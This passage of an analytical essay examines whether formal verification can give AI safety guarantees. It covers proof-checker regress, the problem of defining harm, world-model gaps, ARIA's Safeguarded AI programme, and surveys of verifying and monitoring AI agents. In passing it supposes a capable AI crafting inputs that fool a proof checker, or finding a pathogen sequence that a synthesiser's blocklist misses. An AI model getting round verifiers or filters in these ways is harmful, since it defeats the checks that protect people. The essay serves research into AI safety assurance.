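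The 300 lines don't include the Python interpreter, the operating system or the processor, any of which may contain a fault. Yampolskiy asks whether a proof could carry an attack on its verifier. This worry is reasonable when a very capable AI writes the proof, because the AI could search for an input that makes a faulty checker accept a false theorem. Designers can reduce the danger by verifying more of the layers underneath, as Myreen and Davis did for Milawa down to its machine code. But Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through the physical properties of the hardware, so there is always a layer that nobody has proved correct.

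The regress is therefore a good argument against claims of certainty, but it doesn't show that the provable set is empty, since whether T contains a proof doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked it. It applies equally to the tank controller and to every theorem in mathematics, including Gödel's, so it isn't specific to intelligent programs. Yampolskiy accepts that it applies to his own argument, which he describes as probably correct but not guaranteed to be.

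### Harm in the physical world

Even if the checker is perfect and the verifier's theory is sound, a proof establishes only that Safe(e) holds. Someone still has to make sure that this formula means what people mean by "safe". Carlson, who hoped that each generation of AI could prove the next one safe, calls the resulting proof "weak" because the field has no precise definition of safety.

For some tasks the formula is easy to write. If an AI translates a program from one language into another, the specification can require the two programs to give the same output for every permitted input. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". A verifier can't use that English phrase until someone has defined harm and causation in terms of the world model.

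Harm is difficult to define in a way that a verifier can check. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Even a perfect theory of molecules wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

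A designer may use a proxy that is easier to define. For the DNA synthesiser, this could be a list of known dangerous sequences. The machine provably makes none of them, but someone may design a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and a capable AI with a reason to get past the machine would look for one. Restricting the synthesiser to sequences already known to be harmless would prevent this, but it would also rule out much useful research. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest learning specifications from human behaviour. They acknowledge that even unlimited data of this kind would usually fit many different sets of preferences.

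The world model has a similar problem. Seshia and Sadigh, whom Yampolskiy quotes, warn that it may be impossible even to list all the features of the environment that a model has to include. If the model leaves out a way for harm to happen, a valid proof based on it can wrongly conclude that the harm won't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee. This works for uncertainties the modellers have thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this requires a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, while the verifier has to exclude every harmful plan, so the world could be predictable enough for the attacker but not for the verifier.

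Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is right, and a good reason to write the model down. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, and calling the result a "guarantee" may lead people to forget them.

This objection doesn't depend on Gödel or Löb, so a complete answer to the logical objection would not resolve it. The incompleteness theorems don't apply to the theory of addition without multiplication, yet a specification written in that theory's language could describe harm just as badly. Unlike the logical objection, this one allows for partial success. A designer who can't define harm may still be able to prove that nobody can log in without a password.

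### What people have verified so far

Recent programmes have focused on such narrower goals. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical safety guarantees and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

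ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, to develop AI systems with verifiable guarantees, but its original funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, now marks that part of the programme as cancelled. Ammann writes that the money has gone to software tools that let many AI agents produce formal models and proofs. AI would do the searching, while the checker stays "small and trusted". She expects people will then have to focus their scrutiny on the specifications and assumptions, which is where the risk lies according to the previous objection.

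Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) announces a competition within the £59 million programme, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified defences and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. The call includes the question of which security-critical systems people can verify today, so the answer was still open when it appeared. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has also invited research proposals for AI that combines machine learning with checkable reasoning.

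The finished work is mostly mathematics and ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified with what they call "gargantuan effort". AI has since greatly reduced the effort that large formal projects take. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers and a 986,000-line body of formal economics written by language models. Its author, a specialist in formal methods who works with a group of AI agents, argues that checking has become essential to working productively at the speed of AI, but doesn't claim that others would have the same experience. None of these projects is an agent. The economics work may prove that conclusions follow from definitions, but not that a real economy fits them.

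Formal verification remains rare in working systems outside such projects, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using language models to prove code correct. The value of verification for safety depends on how closely the formal model matches the machine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this match among its criteria for judging formal evidence, along with the soundness of the proofs and the quality of the tools.

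Research on AI agents themselves comes closest to the critics' question. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on verifying the plans of agents built on language models. Only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it works, has a demonstrated record in commercial use, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. When language models translate instructions into formal specifications, the results are usually well-formed but often differ in meaning from the instructions, so a verifier may prove the wrong statement.

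The survey also highlights an experiment with agents that carry out transactions using software tools. A monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to do the job, and a proof that it never takes a forbidden step doesn't show that it can find one. No method in the survey combines sound guarantees, completeness, large scale, a faithful link to meaning and preserved usefulness.
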